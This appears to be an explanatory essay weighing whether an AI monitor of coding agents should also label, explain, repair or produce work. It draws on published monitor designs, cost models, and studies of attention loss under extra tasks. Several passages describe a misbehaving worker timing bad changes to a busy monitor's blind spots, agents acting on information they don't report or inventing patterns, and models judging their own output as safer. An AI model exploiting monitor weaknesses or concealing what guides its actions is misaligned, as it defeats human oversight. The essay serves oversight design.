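# Should the monitor of an AI system also do productive work?

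## What a monitor does and what else it could be asked to do

In AI safety, monitoring means checking what an AI system produces or does so that someone can stop harmful or mistaken parts before they cause damage. The system being checked is the worker. The monitor is the person or model that checks it and can flag, block or escalate what it submits. When the monitor is a model, operators usually want a trusted model, one they are confident will not deliberately work against them. Such a model is often weaker than the worker.

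Trusted people and trusted models are scarce, and a monitor that has just read a piece of work could do more than check it. A dedicated monitor only checks work, while one in a combined role also labels, explains, edits or produces it. Whether combining roles is worthwhile depends on what the extra work saves and how many more bad items the monitor misses because of it.

A software company might have a coding agent that submits changes to the company's code all day, such as a bug fix, a new search page, or an upgraded library. Before a change takes effect, a monitor reads it alongside the request behind it and scores it from 0 to 100, with higher scores for changes that look more likely to be harmful or wrong. The monitor lets low-scoring changes through, sends doubtful ones to an engineer, and blocks the ones that look worst. Bad changes can look routine. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review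 to Claude Code* describes one such change, a single line that would have broken authentication for a live service. An AI reviewer flagged it, and the engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught it alone.

### Scores and thresholds

The threshold is the score at or above which the monitor flags a change, whether flagging means blocking or escalating. The catch rate is the share of bad changes that the monitor flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good changes it flags. Suppose four bad changes score 94, 81, 62 and 38, and six good ones score 71, 55, 44, 20, 12 and 5.

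| Threshold | Changes flagged | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 2 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 0 of 6 (0%) |
| 60 | 4 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| 30 | 7 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 3 of 6 (50%) |

Lowering the threshold from 75 to 30 doubles the catch rate but also holds up half of the good changes. No threshold catches all four bad changes with fewer than three false alarms, because one bad change scores 38, lower than three of the good ones. Moving the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other, so to improve both rates at once, the monitor has to get better at telling good changes from bad ones.

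An extra duty could do harm in two ways. It could make the monitor more lenient overall, which an operator can correct by lowering the threshold. It could also make the scores of good and bad changes overlap more, and no threshold can restore the monitor's lost ability to tell them apart.

Far fewer than four in ten changes in real streams are bad, so even a monitor with a low false-alarm rate can flag mostly good changes. If 5 in 1,000 changes are bad, a monitor with a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 2% flags 4 bad changes and about 20 good ones, which means about five in six flags waste somebody's time.

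Where to put the threshold depends on what each error costs. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe how OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, made this choice for its AI code reviewer. They wanted findings with a high expected value, which in simplified notation is

$$pS - V - (1-p)F$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the finding is correct, $S$ is the loss it prevents if so, $V$ is the effort a person spends verifying it, and $F$ is the damage from a false alarm. The value is positive only when $p > (V+F)/(S+F)$. If $V$ and $F$ are half an hour each, a bug that would waste 20 hours is worth reporting at a probability of 5%, while a bug that would waste one hour is worth reporting only above 67%. OpenAI accepted a somewhat lower catch rate to get fewer false alarms, reasoning that developers bypass a noisy tool.

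### Monitors in production

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a working monitor that checks actions by the company's coding agent, Claude Code, before they run. The monitor checks shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, but not reading files or editing code inside the project. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's prose or tool outputs, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. On the first pass, the monitor gives only a yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it decides to block, the same model reads the same text again and reasons about it.

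On 10,000 real commands from Anthropic's employees, the second pass cut the false-alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. On 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, it also cut the catch rate from 93.4% to 83%, though with so few actions, each one changes the rate by about two points. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it.

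OpenAI runs a similar check on its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a closed-off area where the agent can do limited damage. The monitor reviewed the other 720, approving 713 and denying 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to carry on, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. The monitor caught 90.3% of synthetic cases of overstepping.

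When either monitor denies a command, it gives a reason and leaves the worker to find another approach, without rewriting the command itself. Repeated denials stop the worker. In Claude Code, three denials in a row or twenty in a session bring in a human, or end the run if no human is available. Anthropic's code reviewer is closer to the running example because it reads proposed code changes, and its role is similarly limited. It comments on bugs and ranks them by severity, but a person still decides whether to approve the change. Each review costs $15 to $25 on average.

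### Five extra duties

A monitor could do much more than this. The duties below start with those that leave the worker's change alone, then cover those that alter or replace it, and end with work unrelated to it.

| Extra duty | The monitor also reads | It also writes | It becomes responsible for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling the change for later training or statistics | A labelling guide | A category and a severity grade | The accuracy of a dataset that other people rely on |
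| Explaining the verdict | Enough surrounding code to support a reason | A rationale for the worker or an engineer | The reason as well as the verdict |
| Repairing a flagged change | The surrounding code, the tests, the details of the request | An edit inside the worker's change | Whether the repaired change works and is safe |
| Writing a replacement | The request, more than the worker's attempt | The whole change | Everything the worker had to answer for |
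| Doing unrelated work between checks | Material with no link to the change | Documentation, say, or answers to support tickets | A second queue with its own deadlines |

A wrong label can have wider effects than a wrong verdict on a single change, because it can end up in the training data of the next worker. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude label its own conversations to find misuse. After each response, Claude is instructed to state whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how high a priority it is for human review, whether Claude refused, and in one sentence why. This also merges the two roles, but by giving the worker part of the monitor's job. On Claude Fable 5, the method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority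 ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't account for harm that both miss.

Labels for training can also need a different threshold from verdicts in use. Trębacz and colleagues explain that in code review, a check used in training should catch as many mistakes as possible, even if it raises false alarms, while a deployed reviewer should raise few false alarms, even if it misses some mistakes. They warn that a single verifier for both jobs risks failing at both. Storing the raw score and applying two thresholds would remove some of this conflict, but not all of it, because a check in training can use extra information about the task that a deployed reviewer doesn't have.

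Monitors already give reasons routinely, as the two command monitors show. A reason such as "This deletes the customer table and there is no backup" gives the engineer a claim to check, which a score of 81 does not. People do act on such comments. Authors changed their code after 52.7% of those from OpenAI's reviewer. But a confident wrong reason can send an engineer to the wrong file.

A monitor that also repairs the worker's output changes the thing it judges. Suppose the worker's new search page shows customer records to anyone who is logged in. The monitor adds the missing permission check and passes the change, so it has approved some of its own code. Control protocols are fixed procedures that trusted people and models use to check and limit an AI they do not assume to be trustworthy. An early paper on these protocols, *AI Control* (Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2024), found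 that it can help to have a trusted model edit a stronger model's code.

Writing a replacement goes further, and it loses one of monitoring's main advantages, which is that checking can take less computation than doing the work. OpenAI's reviewer found a large share of known severe bugs while using a small fraction of the computation that had gone into writing the code. A monitor that writes the whole change needs all the computation that writing takes. If it is also weaker than the worker, the company probably gets worse code, and nobody has checked it yet.

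Unrelated work doesn't alter the change being checked and competes only for the monitor's time and attention. An operator can start a model afresh for every check, with nothing from the other job in its context, but a person carries thoughts of one job into the other.

### The opening case for combining

The argument from scarcity has become stronger as workers have become faster. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and that "human code review has become a new bottleneck". Reviewers skim many changes that they need to read closely. When a trusted engineer does read one closely, it seems wasteful to use only their yes or no and discard everything else they learned about it.

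When a model processes a long text, the system can cache the result, so a second question about the same text takes little computation beyond generating the answer. Zhang and colleagues rely on this for their labels, and the second pass in Claude Code's monitor reuses nearly all of the first. Caching saves a larger share of the computation for labels and short explanations than for repairs, which need further reading and longer answers.

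A repair saves a round trip, in which the monitor sends the change back, the worker tries again and the monitor reads the new version. The number of round trips saved depends heavily on what is being monitored. In OpenAI's snapshot of Codex commands, a monitor able to make repairs could have saved at most seven round trips in 10,000 actions. It could save far more in code review, where OpenAI's reviewer commented on 36% of the changes that Codex had written entirely by itself, and 46% of those comments led the author to alter the code.

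Watching a stream that is nearly always fine is tiring, and a second task might also keep a human monitor alert. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) shows how badly people can do at repetitive approval. In a study of 1,053 paid testers working on code, researchers replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% once they had seen 50 or more requests.

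### The opening case against

The same study is at least as useful to the other side, because the testers were working on a coding task when the permission requests interrupted them, which is a combined role of a kind. Overall they caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, against 89% for the automated monitor. The study doesn't show how much of that gap comes from divided attention, because Anthropic compared the testers with a model and not with people who only watched. Repetition may explain much of the result, and so may the fact that the testers weren't told what the study was measuring.

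A monitor that repairs or replaces a change also judges its own work, and there is evidence that models do this badly. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models rate an action as safer when it appears as their own earlier output.

The remaining worry is that a monitor with productive work of its own would be under pressure to keep output moving. OpenAI made its command monitor a separate agent partly for this reason. Developers optimise the worker to finish the user's task, and Trębacz and colleagues argue that this creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as an obstacle. A monitor that also had to deliver working code would come under some of the same pressure. They give this as a reason for the design but report no trial of a single agent in both roles, so the size of the effect is unknown. A human engineer who has to release forty changes by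 Friday, and who alone decides which are safe, has a similar reason to rush the review.

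## Comparing the saving with the added risk

To weigh the two opening cases against each other, an operator can work out what one change costs on average under each arrangement. Suppose a share $q$ of changes is bad. A dedicated monitor has catch rate $r_0$ and false-alarm rate $f_0$, and a combined monitor has $r_1$ and $f_1$. Each miss loses $L$, and each false alarm costs $c$ to handle. Checking the change and getting the extra duty done costs $k_0$ when two people or models split the jobs, and $k_1$ when the monitor does both. With a dedicated monitor, the expected cost per change is

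$$k_0 + q(1-r_0)L + (1-q)f_0c$$

and with a combined one it is

$$k_1 + q(1-r_1)L + (1-q)f_1c$$

If $S = k_0 - k_1$ is the saving, combining pays when

$$S > q(r_0-r_1)L + (1-q)(f_1-f_0)c$$

The first term on the right is the loss from extra misses, and the second is the loss from extra false alarms. Either could be negative if the second duty makes the monitor better at checking. The rule assumes that the monitor does the extra work as well as a specialist would. If its labels or repairs are worse, that loss is subtracted from $S$.

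### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. Combining saves $0.20 per change, which is about seven seconds of an engineer's time at $100 an hour. It lowers the catch rate from 0.95 to 0.90 and raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to 2%. A miss loses $1 million and a false alarm costs $5, or three minutes of the engineer's time. Combining then pays if

$$0.20 > 50{,}000\,q + 0.05\,(1-q)$$

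which holds as long as fewer than about 3 changes in a million are bad.

| Per million changes | If 1 is bad | If 10 are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Saving | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Cost of extra false alarms | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected extra misses | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Expected loss from extra misses | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| Net result of combining | $100,000 gain | $350,000 loss |

An operator in the right-hand column might never notice the mistake, because with half an extra miss expected per million changes, there is about a 60% chance that none occurs. The accounts would then show a profit of $150,000, even though the decision was a bad one when it was made.

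The rule applies to ordinary bugs as well as catastrophes, because the miss term depends on the share of bad changes multiplied by the loss from each. Ten disasters per million changes at $1 million each and 5 ordinary bugs per 1,000 changes at $2,000 each both come to $10 per change. In either case, with the other figures unchanged, combining the two jobs saves money only if the catch rate falls by less than 1.5 percentage points. Detecting a drop that small takes thousands of planted faults (known bad items put into the stream).

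### What a shared model call saves

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, break a model monitor's cost into tokens (the word fragments that models process) read and tokens written, each at its own price. If the monitor reads its input once and the operator averages several sampled answers, the cost of a check is roughly

$$p_{\text{in}}\,n_{\text{in}} + m\,p_{\text{out}}\,n_{\text{out}}$$

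where $n_{\text{in}}$ and $n_{\text{out}}$ are the tokens read and written, $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ their prices, and $m$ the number of samples. One call that does two jobs reads the input once instead of twice, but it still has to write both answers.

Caching already removes most of the cost of the second reading. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Putting text into a 30-minute cache costs $2.50 per million tokens, and reading it back costs $0.10. Suppose the change and its surrounding code take up 20,000 tokens, the verdict 300 tokens and an explanation 500 tokens.

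| Cost in cents | Two calls, no cache | Two calls, cached | One shared call |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reading | 4.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Second reading | 4.0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Verdict | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Explanation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 8.8 | 6.0 | 4.8 |

The shared call saves 4 cents compared with two uncached calls but only 1.2 cents compared with two cached ones. The prices for Claude Sonnet 5 in Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) give almost the same saving, 1.4 cents. In the worked example, the extra false alarms alone cost 5 cents per change, so a saving of 1.2 cents wouldn't justify combining even if no change were bad.

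The saving is even smaller for duties that only flagged changes need, such as explaining a denial. If the monitor flags 2% of changes, rereading those at full price adds an average of 0.08 cents per change.

A shared call could save a significant amount of money on reasoning. Pramod and colleagues estimate that a model writes ten to a hundred times as many tokens when it reasons before answering. At the prices above, 5,000 tokens of reasoning cost 5 cents, more than reading the change did, and a separate call for the explanation might have to repeat much of that reasoning. The operator can avoid the repetition by recording the verdict first and then asking for the explanation in the same conversation. The model still has its earlier reasoning, and the request for an explanation comes too late to affect the verdict.

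A repair requires reading another 10,000 tokens of code and writing 3,000, which costs 5 cents, not counting the cost of running the tests. Doing the repair and the monitoring in the same call saves none of that.

### Published costs and escalation rates

Checking a single action is already cheap. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) had models judge recorded runs of coding agents step by step. Per 1,000 steps, the judge cost $0.30 with GPT-4.1-mini and $15 with Claude Opus 4. Both models are old by now, but the comparison is still useful. Claude Opus 4 caught 93% of the bad runs and GPT-4.1-mini caught 95%, with the same false-alarm rate of 5.6%. Even at the higher price, a step costs 1.5 cents to check, so sparing the monitor a second reading would save far less than $0.20.

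Long histories and long reasoning increase the computation a monitor needs. If a monitor rereads the whole history at every check, the amount it reads grows with the square of the number of messages. For 100 messages of 500 tokens each, it reads about 2.5 million tokens, compared with 50,000 if it reads each message once. In one of Felicia and colleagues' tests, a judge that saw only the last five steps gave more timely warnings than one that saw everything. *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) compares a detector that reads an agent's internal activity with a monitor that reads its written reasoning. The paper's figures imply that the monitor uses roughly ten times as much computation as the agent itself.

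Operators save money by running the expensive check rarely. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a system in which cheap checks settle most decisions and a model judges only 3.1% of them. Each judgement takes 1.2 seconds, but the average delay is 0.07 seconds per run, compared with 2.4 seconds if the model judged everything. In *StepShield*, pattern-matching rules send 25.8% of steps to a model. People review even fewer actions. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's command monitor stops sessions for human approval about 200 times less often than manual approval does. Fayyazi and colleagues tested a model approver that referred a quarter of the requests it received to a person.

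Changes escalated to a person are much more likely to be bad, so the break-even calculation is different for them. Suppose 10 changes in a million are bad, and a first monitor escalates 1% of all changes, including nine of the ten bad ones. Nine of every 10,000 escalated changes are then bad, or 900 in a million. If an extra duty lowers the engineer's catch rate at that stage by five percentage points, the expected loss is $45 per escalated change, far more than the $0.20 saving. The operator therefore has to apply the rule separately at each stage.

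### Where the rule is weak

Nobody knows the share of bad changes to within a few parts in a million. To be 95% confident that it is below 3 in a million, an operator would have to examine about a million changes with a method that misses nothing, and find no bad ones. Benchmarks don't help estimate it, because their builders include enough bad cases to study. In the main *StepShield* test set, 8.1% of runs are bad, about 27,000 times the break-even share in the example. Trębacz and colleagues likewise used synthetic cases because OpenAI's own traffic contained too few dangerous ones.

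Pramod and colleagues avoid the problem by holding the false-alarm rate fixed and comparing catch rates. An operator can do the same by setting thresholds so that the dedicated and combined monitors raise equally many false alarms. If the combined monitor then catches less, it is worse at distinguishing bad actions from harmless ones. To judge whether the saving is worth that loss, the operator can calculate the break-even share and consider whether the true share could plausibly be higher. If it could, the case for combining the two jobs depends on a guess that it isn't.

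The harm from a false alarm also varies. When a command monitor wrongly denies an action, the agent usually tries another way, as Anthropic notes. But people switch off checks that interrupt them too often. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's users had allowed every command beginning with "python", and Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or chosen not to be asked again about shell commands. A monitor catches nothing in the work of a team that bypasses it. If extra false alarms lead teams that submit 1% of the changes to bypass the monitor, a catch rate of 0.90 drops by nearly another percentage point.

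The loss per miss may have no sensible upper limit. Anthropic grades harm in coding sessions from 0, for harm such as overwriting a scratch file, to 10, for irreversible damage to the whole company, and no single dollar figure covers that range. Suppose a $1,000 loss happens once in 1,000 changes, a $10,000 loss once in 10,000, and so on. Each step adds another $1 to the expected loss per change, so the total depends on the largest loss the operator includes. For the worst harms, it makes more sense to set a minimum catch rate that applies however large the saving, and to use the break-even rule for everything else.

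Finally, the rule treats bad changes as random faults, unrelated to what the monitor is doing. A worker that misbehaves deliberately can choose when to do it, and OpenAI warns that a capable long-running model can learn the blind spots of an approval system. Suppose the combined monitor catches 95% of bad changes for four-fifths of the time, but only 70% while it is busy with a repair. Its average catch rate is still 0.90. But if the worker can tell when the monitor is busy, it can make its bad changes then, when the catch rate is 0.70. The drop from the dedicated monitor's 0.95 is then five times as large, and the break-even share falls from 3 in a million to 0.6 in a million.

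### Spending the money on more checking

An operator who combines the roles can spend the $0.20 saved on a second, dedicated check of every change the first monitor passes. Total spending is then the same as with a dedicated monitor and a separate specialist for the extra duty. Whether this is safer depends on how many of the first monitor's misses the second check catches. If it catches half, the catch rate rises from 0.90 to 0.95, which only makes up for the loss from combining the roles. If the second check also adds a percentage point of false alarms, it has to catch at least 60% of the misses for this arrangement to be better than separate roles when 10 changes in a million are bad.

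If the two checks erred independently, a good monitor would easily reach 60%. In practice, the changes that fool one checker tend to fool the next. Anthropic's study of paid testers gives a rough estimate of this overlap. The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands overall, but only 6 (about 5%) of the 116 that the automated monitor missed. Adding the testers to the monitor would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. These testers were weak checkers, and a careful engineer would probably add more.

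A second call to the same model, with the same view of the session, would probably misjudge many of the same cases as the first. Anthropic tried rewriting its command monitor's instructions so that it would stop misjudging what users had agreed to, and found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. A different model, or one with different information, has a better chance of judging these cases correctly.

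Spending more on dedicated monitoring might also be better than combining the two jobs. Suppose a second check costs $0.20 per change, adds one percentage point to the false alarm rate, and catches half of the 5% of bad changes that the dedicated monitor misses. It pays for itself once more than 10 changes in a million are bad. With all these invented figures, combining the jobs is best when fewer than 3 changes in a million are bad, a single dedicated monitor is best between 3 and 10, and adding more checks is best above 10.

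### Human time

An engineer's hour costs more than the wage if other changes are waiting for that engineer, because those changes are delayed. In a simple queueing model, one reviewer checks changes that arrive at random, and the checks vary in length (formally, they are exponentially distributed). If the reviewer is busy a share $u$ of the time, a new change has on average $u/(1-u)$ changes ahead of it, counting the one under review, and waits one average checking time for each. The average wait is 1.5 checking times when the reviewer is busy 60% of the time, 4 at 80% and 9 at 90%. If a check takes ten minutes on average, going from 60% to 90% lengthens the wait from 15 minutes to an hour and a half.

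Whether extra work has this effect depends on whether the engineer can drop it. If checks take up a share $u_1$ of the day and average $s_1$ minutes, and extra jobs take up $u_2$ and average $s_2$ minutes, the average wait for a check is

$$\frac{u_1s_1+u_2s_2}{1-u_1}$$

provided the engineer always finishes the current job and then takes checks before anything else. If the engineer can drop an extra job the moment a check arrives, the $u_2s_2$ term disappears. If all work goes in order of arrival, the denominator shrinks to $1-u_1-u_2$.

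Here checks fill 60% of the day and extra work another 30%:

| Extra work | Average wait for a ten-minute check |
|---|---|
| None | 15 minutes |
| Jobs that the engineer drops at once | 15 minutes |
| 10-minute jobs finished first, then checks | 23 minutes |
| 60-minute jobs finished first, then checks | 60 minutes |
| 10-minute jobs, all work in order of arrival | 90 minutes |
| 60-minute jobs, all work in order of arrival | 4 hours |

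A half-finished repair is harder to interrupt than labelling old changes, which is easy to stop between items. People also don't switch tasks as cleanly as the formula assumes.

If a change can't take effect until the engineer approves it, a slow review delays the work. If the worker carries on in the meantime, a late flag may be no better than a miss. Pramod and colleagues count a flag as timely only if it comes between the agent's first harmful commitment and the action that completes the harm. When an attacker had planted instructions in a tool's output, that window was typically two messages long. An engineer an hour into a repair would miss it, however good their judgement.

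## How a second task changes what a model notices

Applying the break-even rule requires knowing how much the catch rate falls when the monitor takes on more work. A second task can change what a model notices, even though models don't get tired, because a model's answer depends on everything in the prompt and everything it has already written in that answer. An instruction that focuses on one job can narrow what the model reports. Doing two jobs in one answer can make the model less accurate at one or both. When a model gives many verdicts in one answer, they can influence each other.

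### Focused instructions

For *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) wrote 64 short radiology descriptions, each combining one of eight lung nodules with one of eight urgent findings, such as a tension pneumothorax, in which air trapped around a lung presses on the heart. Shin asked models for a detailed work-up of the nodule (the focused instruction) or for all clinically significant findings (the open instruction). Two language models judged whether each answer mentioned the urgent finding. Shin later tested three larger models on 24 of the descriptions.

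| Model | Descriptions | Urgent finding reported under the focused instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64 | 8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64 | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64 | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64 | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 24, of which 9 usable | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | at most 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 24 | 96% |

With the open instruction, the four models in the main test reported the urgent finding nearly every time. Shin uses this as a control. For model $m$ and description $i$, let $R$ be 1 if the answer mentions the finding and 0 if not. The gap is

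$$IG_{m,i} = R^{\text{open}}_{m,i} - R^{\text{task}}_{m,i}$$

averaged over the descriptions where $R^{\text{open}}_{m,i} = 1$. If a model doesn't report a finding even when asked openly, the case drops out, because the model may simply be unable to recognise it.

The models completed the assigned nodule work-up in 91% of cases, so a test that graded only the work-up would have shown little wrong. An operator who judges a combined monitor by the quality of its labels or explanations could be misled in the same way.

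Claude Opus 4.8 was the exception, reporting 96% of the urgent findings even when the instruction forbade it to mention them and said that doing so would count as a failure. In one answer it called the finding something it "can't ethically ignore". Shin suspects that developers weigh obedience and safety warnings differently in training, but couldn't test this from outside the companies. Neither size nor reasoning explains the difference, since GPT-4o did no better than GPT-4o mini, and GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, reported nothing in the few usable cases.

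One objection is that the models were only following instructions, since they were asked about a nodule and answered about the nodule. This is fair for a third, strict instruction that Shin also tried, which told the models to report only the nodule and brought all four models in the main test down to 0%. It is less convincing for the focused instruction, which did not forbid mentioning other findings. A radiologist who wrote up the nodule and left out the pneumothorax would have made a serious mistake.

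Shin replies that instructions cause the same blindness in people. Viewers counting basketball passes often fail to see a person in a gorilla suit, and eleven of twelve ophthalmologists missed signs of iron toxicity when they were deciding whether the patient had melanoma. Shin measured only what the models wrote, so we can't tell whether they overlooked the finding or recognised it and left it out. The harm is the same either way, but since the models could report the finding when asked, a better instruction might fix the problem without a better model.

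A bigger difficulty in applying the result to monitors is that Shin's models had either the open instruction or the focused one, but not both. A combined monitor would be told both to look for anything harmful and to label, explain or fix the change.

A follow-up experiment suggests that the breadth of the requested answer matters more than the amount of work. When Shin added one specific question about the nodule to an otherwise neutral request, reports of the urgent finding fell from 100% to nearly zero. With three questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 reported the finding 88% of the time, but the OpenAI models never did. Answers averaged 189 characters with one question, 1,046 with three and 1,770 with none. If monitors behave similarly, asking for a single category label could cause them to omit more than asking for a long explanation would.

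Shin also tested a remedy. GPT-4o mini wrote nodule reports for 24 descriptions and left out the urgent finding every time. Shin then gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 each report with the original description and told it to flag any critical finding the report had omitted. It caught all 24 omissions. The same model had reported only 48% of the urgent findings when it wrote the nodule work-up itself, which is good evidence that the instruction made the difference.

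On 24 similar descriptions with no urgent finding, this critic raised three false alerts, or 12%. None invented an emergency. In one, the critic disputed the follow-up recommended for the nodule, and in the other two it flagged missing negative or stability statements. In a stream where 5 in 1,000 changes are bad, a 12% false-alarm rate would mean about 120 false alarms for at most five real catches. The critic is also effectively a dedicated monitor, so Shin's remedy separates the roles again and adds a model call.

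### Agents with chores to do

In *Beyond the Task*, Rahman, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a comparable test on much newer models that had real work to do. In simulated houses, a robot carried out 24 requests such as "Bring me my glasses" while a hazard grew around it. In some runs a puddle crept closer to a power strip. In others a bookshelf tilted more and more, or a damp patch climbed the wall. The robot could message the owner at any time, but nobody had told it to look out for hazards.

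The four models completed 92% to 100% of the requests. In 60 runs with a growing hazard, they warned the owner once. The hazard was in the robot's view during 51% to 81% of the requests, depending on the model. When Rahman and colleagues showed the models images of the hazard in order and gave them no task, every model said in every conversation that the hazard was growing.

The researchers also planted shortcuts, such as an arrow on the floor pointing to the room that held the next item. When a shortcut was there, GPT-6.1 Sol went to the right room first 23 percentage points more often, but it mentioned the shortcut in only 7% of runs. So a model can act on information it doesn't report. Giving the agents more memory barely changed what they noticed. Lowering the reasoning effort made no difference either in the two models where the researchers tried it.

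In another set of runs, an extra sentence in the first request asked the agent to say if it noticed any pattern or anything unusual while it worked. This is closer to a combined role than anything in Shin's study, because the agent had both a main job and a standing request to report. To measure false reports, the researchers switched off the planted patterns and counted the runs where an agent still reported one.

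| Agent | Runs with a hazard warning: not asked | Asked | Runs with an invented pattern: not asked | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 13% | 27% | 40% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 33% | 67% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7% | 0% | 33% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0% | 14% | 60% | 71% |

Each figure comes from about 15 runs, so a single run shifts it by about seven percentage points, and the changes in the warning columns are small. But even after being asked to speak up, no agent warned the owner in more than a third of its runs, and all four invented more patterns. A monitor that behaved this way would have a low catch rate and raise more false alarms.

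It is uncertain how much of the loss comes from the chores. The extra sentence was about patterns and unusual things, not dangers, and a monitor's instructions would be more specific. The comparison without a task was also easy, because the researchers had already picked images that showed the hazard. They didn't test a robot whose only job was to patrol the house, which would have been a fairer comparison.

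Claude Opus performed very differently in the two studies. Version 4.8 reported nearly every urgent finding in the radiology descriptions, while the newer 5.5 warned of a growing hazard in one of 15 runs when it wasn't asked, and in none when it was. The radiology descriptions stated the finding plainly, but an agent could notice the household hazard only by comparing what it saw over many requests. A bad code change can be as visible as a deleted permission check on one line, or it can be a weakness that appears only when several harmless-looking changes are combined. Good results on the first kind are little evidence of how a model will do on the second.

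Splitting the work among several agents didn't help. When three robots reported to a coordinating model that had no camera, none of the messages the researchers could read warned of the hazard, and the owner never heard about it. The robots passed on what their assignments called for. An engineer who relies on a monitor's explanation is in a similar position to the coordinator.

### Two tasks in one answer

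Dual-task interference is the loss of performance on one task caused by doing another at the same time. Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, measured it with a set of tests called CogLoadBench. They gave five open models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, the same problems with and without a side task, and scored only the answer to the main problem. The side tasks were remembering a sequence of three words, counting a keyword and doing arithmetic.

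| Main problem | Alone | With memory task | With counting | With arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths word problems | 88.3% | 88.5% | 82.2% | 85.1% |
| Following a chain of facts | 97.2% | 95.9% | 94.8% | 94.3% |
| Completing analogies | 45.0% | 38.5% | 40.8% | 38.6% |

Remembering three words didn't lower the models' maths scores, but counting lowered them by six points. Tasks that need active processing seem to interfere more, at least when the main problem is one that the models usually solve. Every side task hurt performance on analogies, the hardest of the three types of problem, and the worst reduced the number of correct answers by about 14%. The worst reduction was about 7% in maths and only 3% on chains of facts. Three types of problem are too few to establish a rule, but if side tasks do more harm on harder problems, a second duty would most reduce a monitor's ability to catch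 the subtle faults that are already difficult for it.

The order of the material mattered far more. When Gupta and colleagues mixed together the steps of several maths problems, without removing anything, accuracy fell from 89.5% to 55.1%. An operator might therefore gain more by giving the monitor a clearly organised change than by taking away its extra duty.

A side task also makes the prompt longer, and length alone can lower accuracy. Dai and Fan (2026) controlled for this in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*. They recorded the longest sequence of identical items that each model could usually count exactly, then placed another task before the sequence. Some versions required real work, such as following pointers from entry to entry or applying a rule to a grid of digits at 60% of the difficulty the model could manage. The control versions added equally long text that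 required little work, either a reading question or a grid with the answer printed beside it.

The controls left the countable length at 90% to 103% of normal. The pointer chain cut it to 67% for Claude Sonnet 5 in all five repetitions. The grid rule cut it to 81% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which Dai and Fan couldn't distinguish from the 91% of the matched control. Every other demanding task left the countable length about where the controls did. Performance can also drop on the other task. With the grid rule, Claude Sonnet 5 kept most of its counting ability but got the grid right only 65% of the time.

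In their single runs, applying a rule to a row of digits seemed to reduce the length a model could count, by 36% in one model and 28% in the other. Over five runs, the difference from the controls disappeared, so a single test of a combined monitor can mislead.

### Forgotten instructions

A monitor with two jobs has to follow two sets of instructions at once. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) tested whether models forget one of them. The prompts asked for a piece of writing that followed a formatting rule, such as using only capital letters or ending with a set phrase. Mittal then added trivia questions, multiple-choice questions, arithmetic or an article to summarise, and used a program to check whether the answer still followed the rule.

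Without extra tasks, the three models (o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B) obeyed 86% to 89% of the rules. According to Mittal's summary, compliance fell by 2 to 21 points under load, though the average falls for the separate conditions range from 1.1 to 19.5. Compliance fell most for rules about the end of the answer, including a 50-point drop for one type in DeepSeek-V3.1. It hardly fell for bans, such as never using a comma. Each type had only six prompts, so the figures for single types are rough, but they suggest that a monitor is more likely to forget a step it has to take after finishing a long repair, such as giving the verdict, than a rule it applies throughout.

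A reminder probably helps, but by less than this experiment suggests. Compliance rose to between 90% and 100% when the prompt put the rule at the top, under a heading in capitals, and ended by telling the model to follow the formatting instructions. But that prompt also dropped the original writing task, leaving only the rule and the added task. Having less to do may explain why most models did better than they had with no added task at all.

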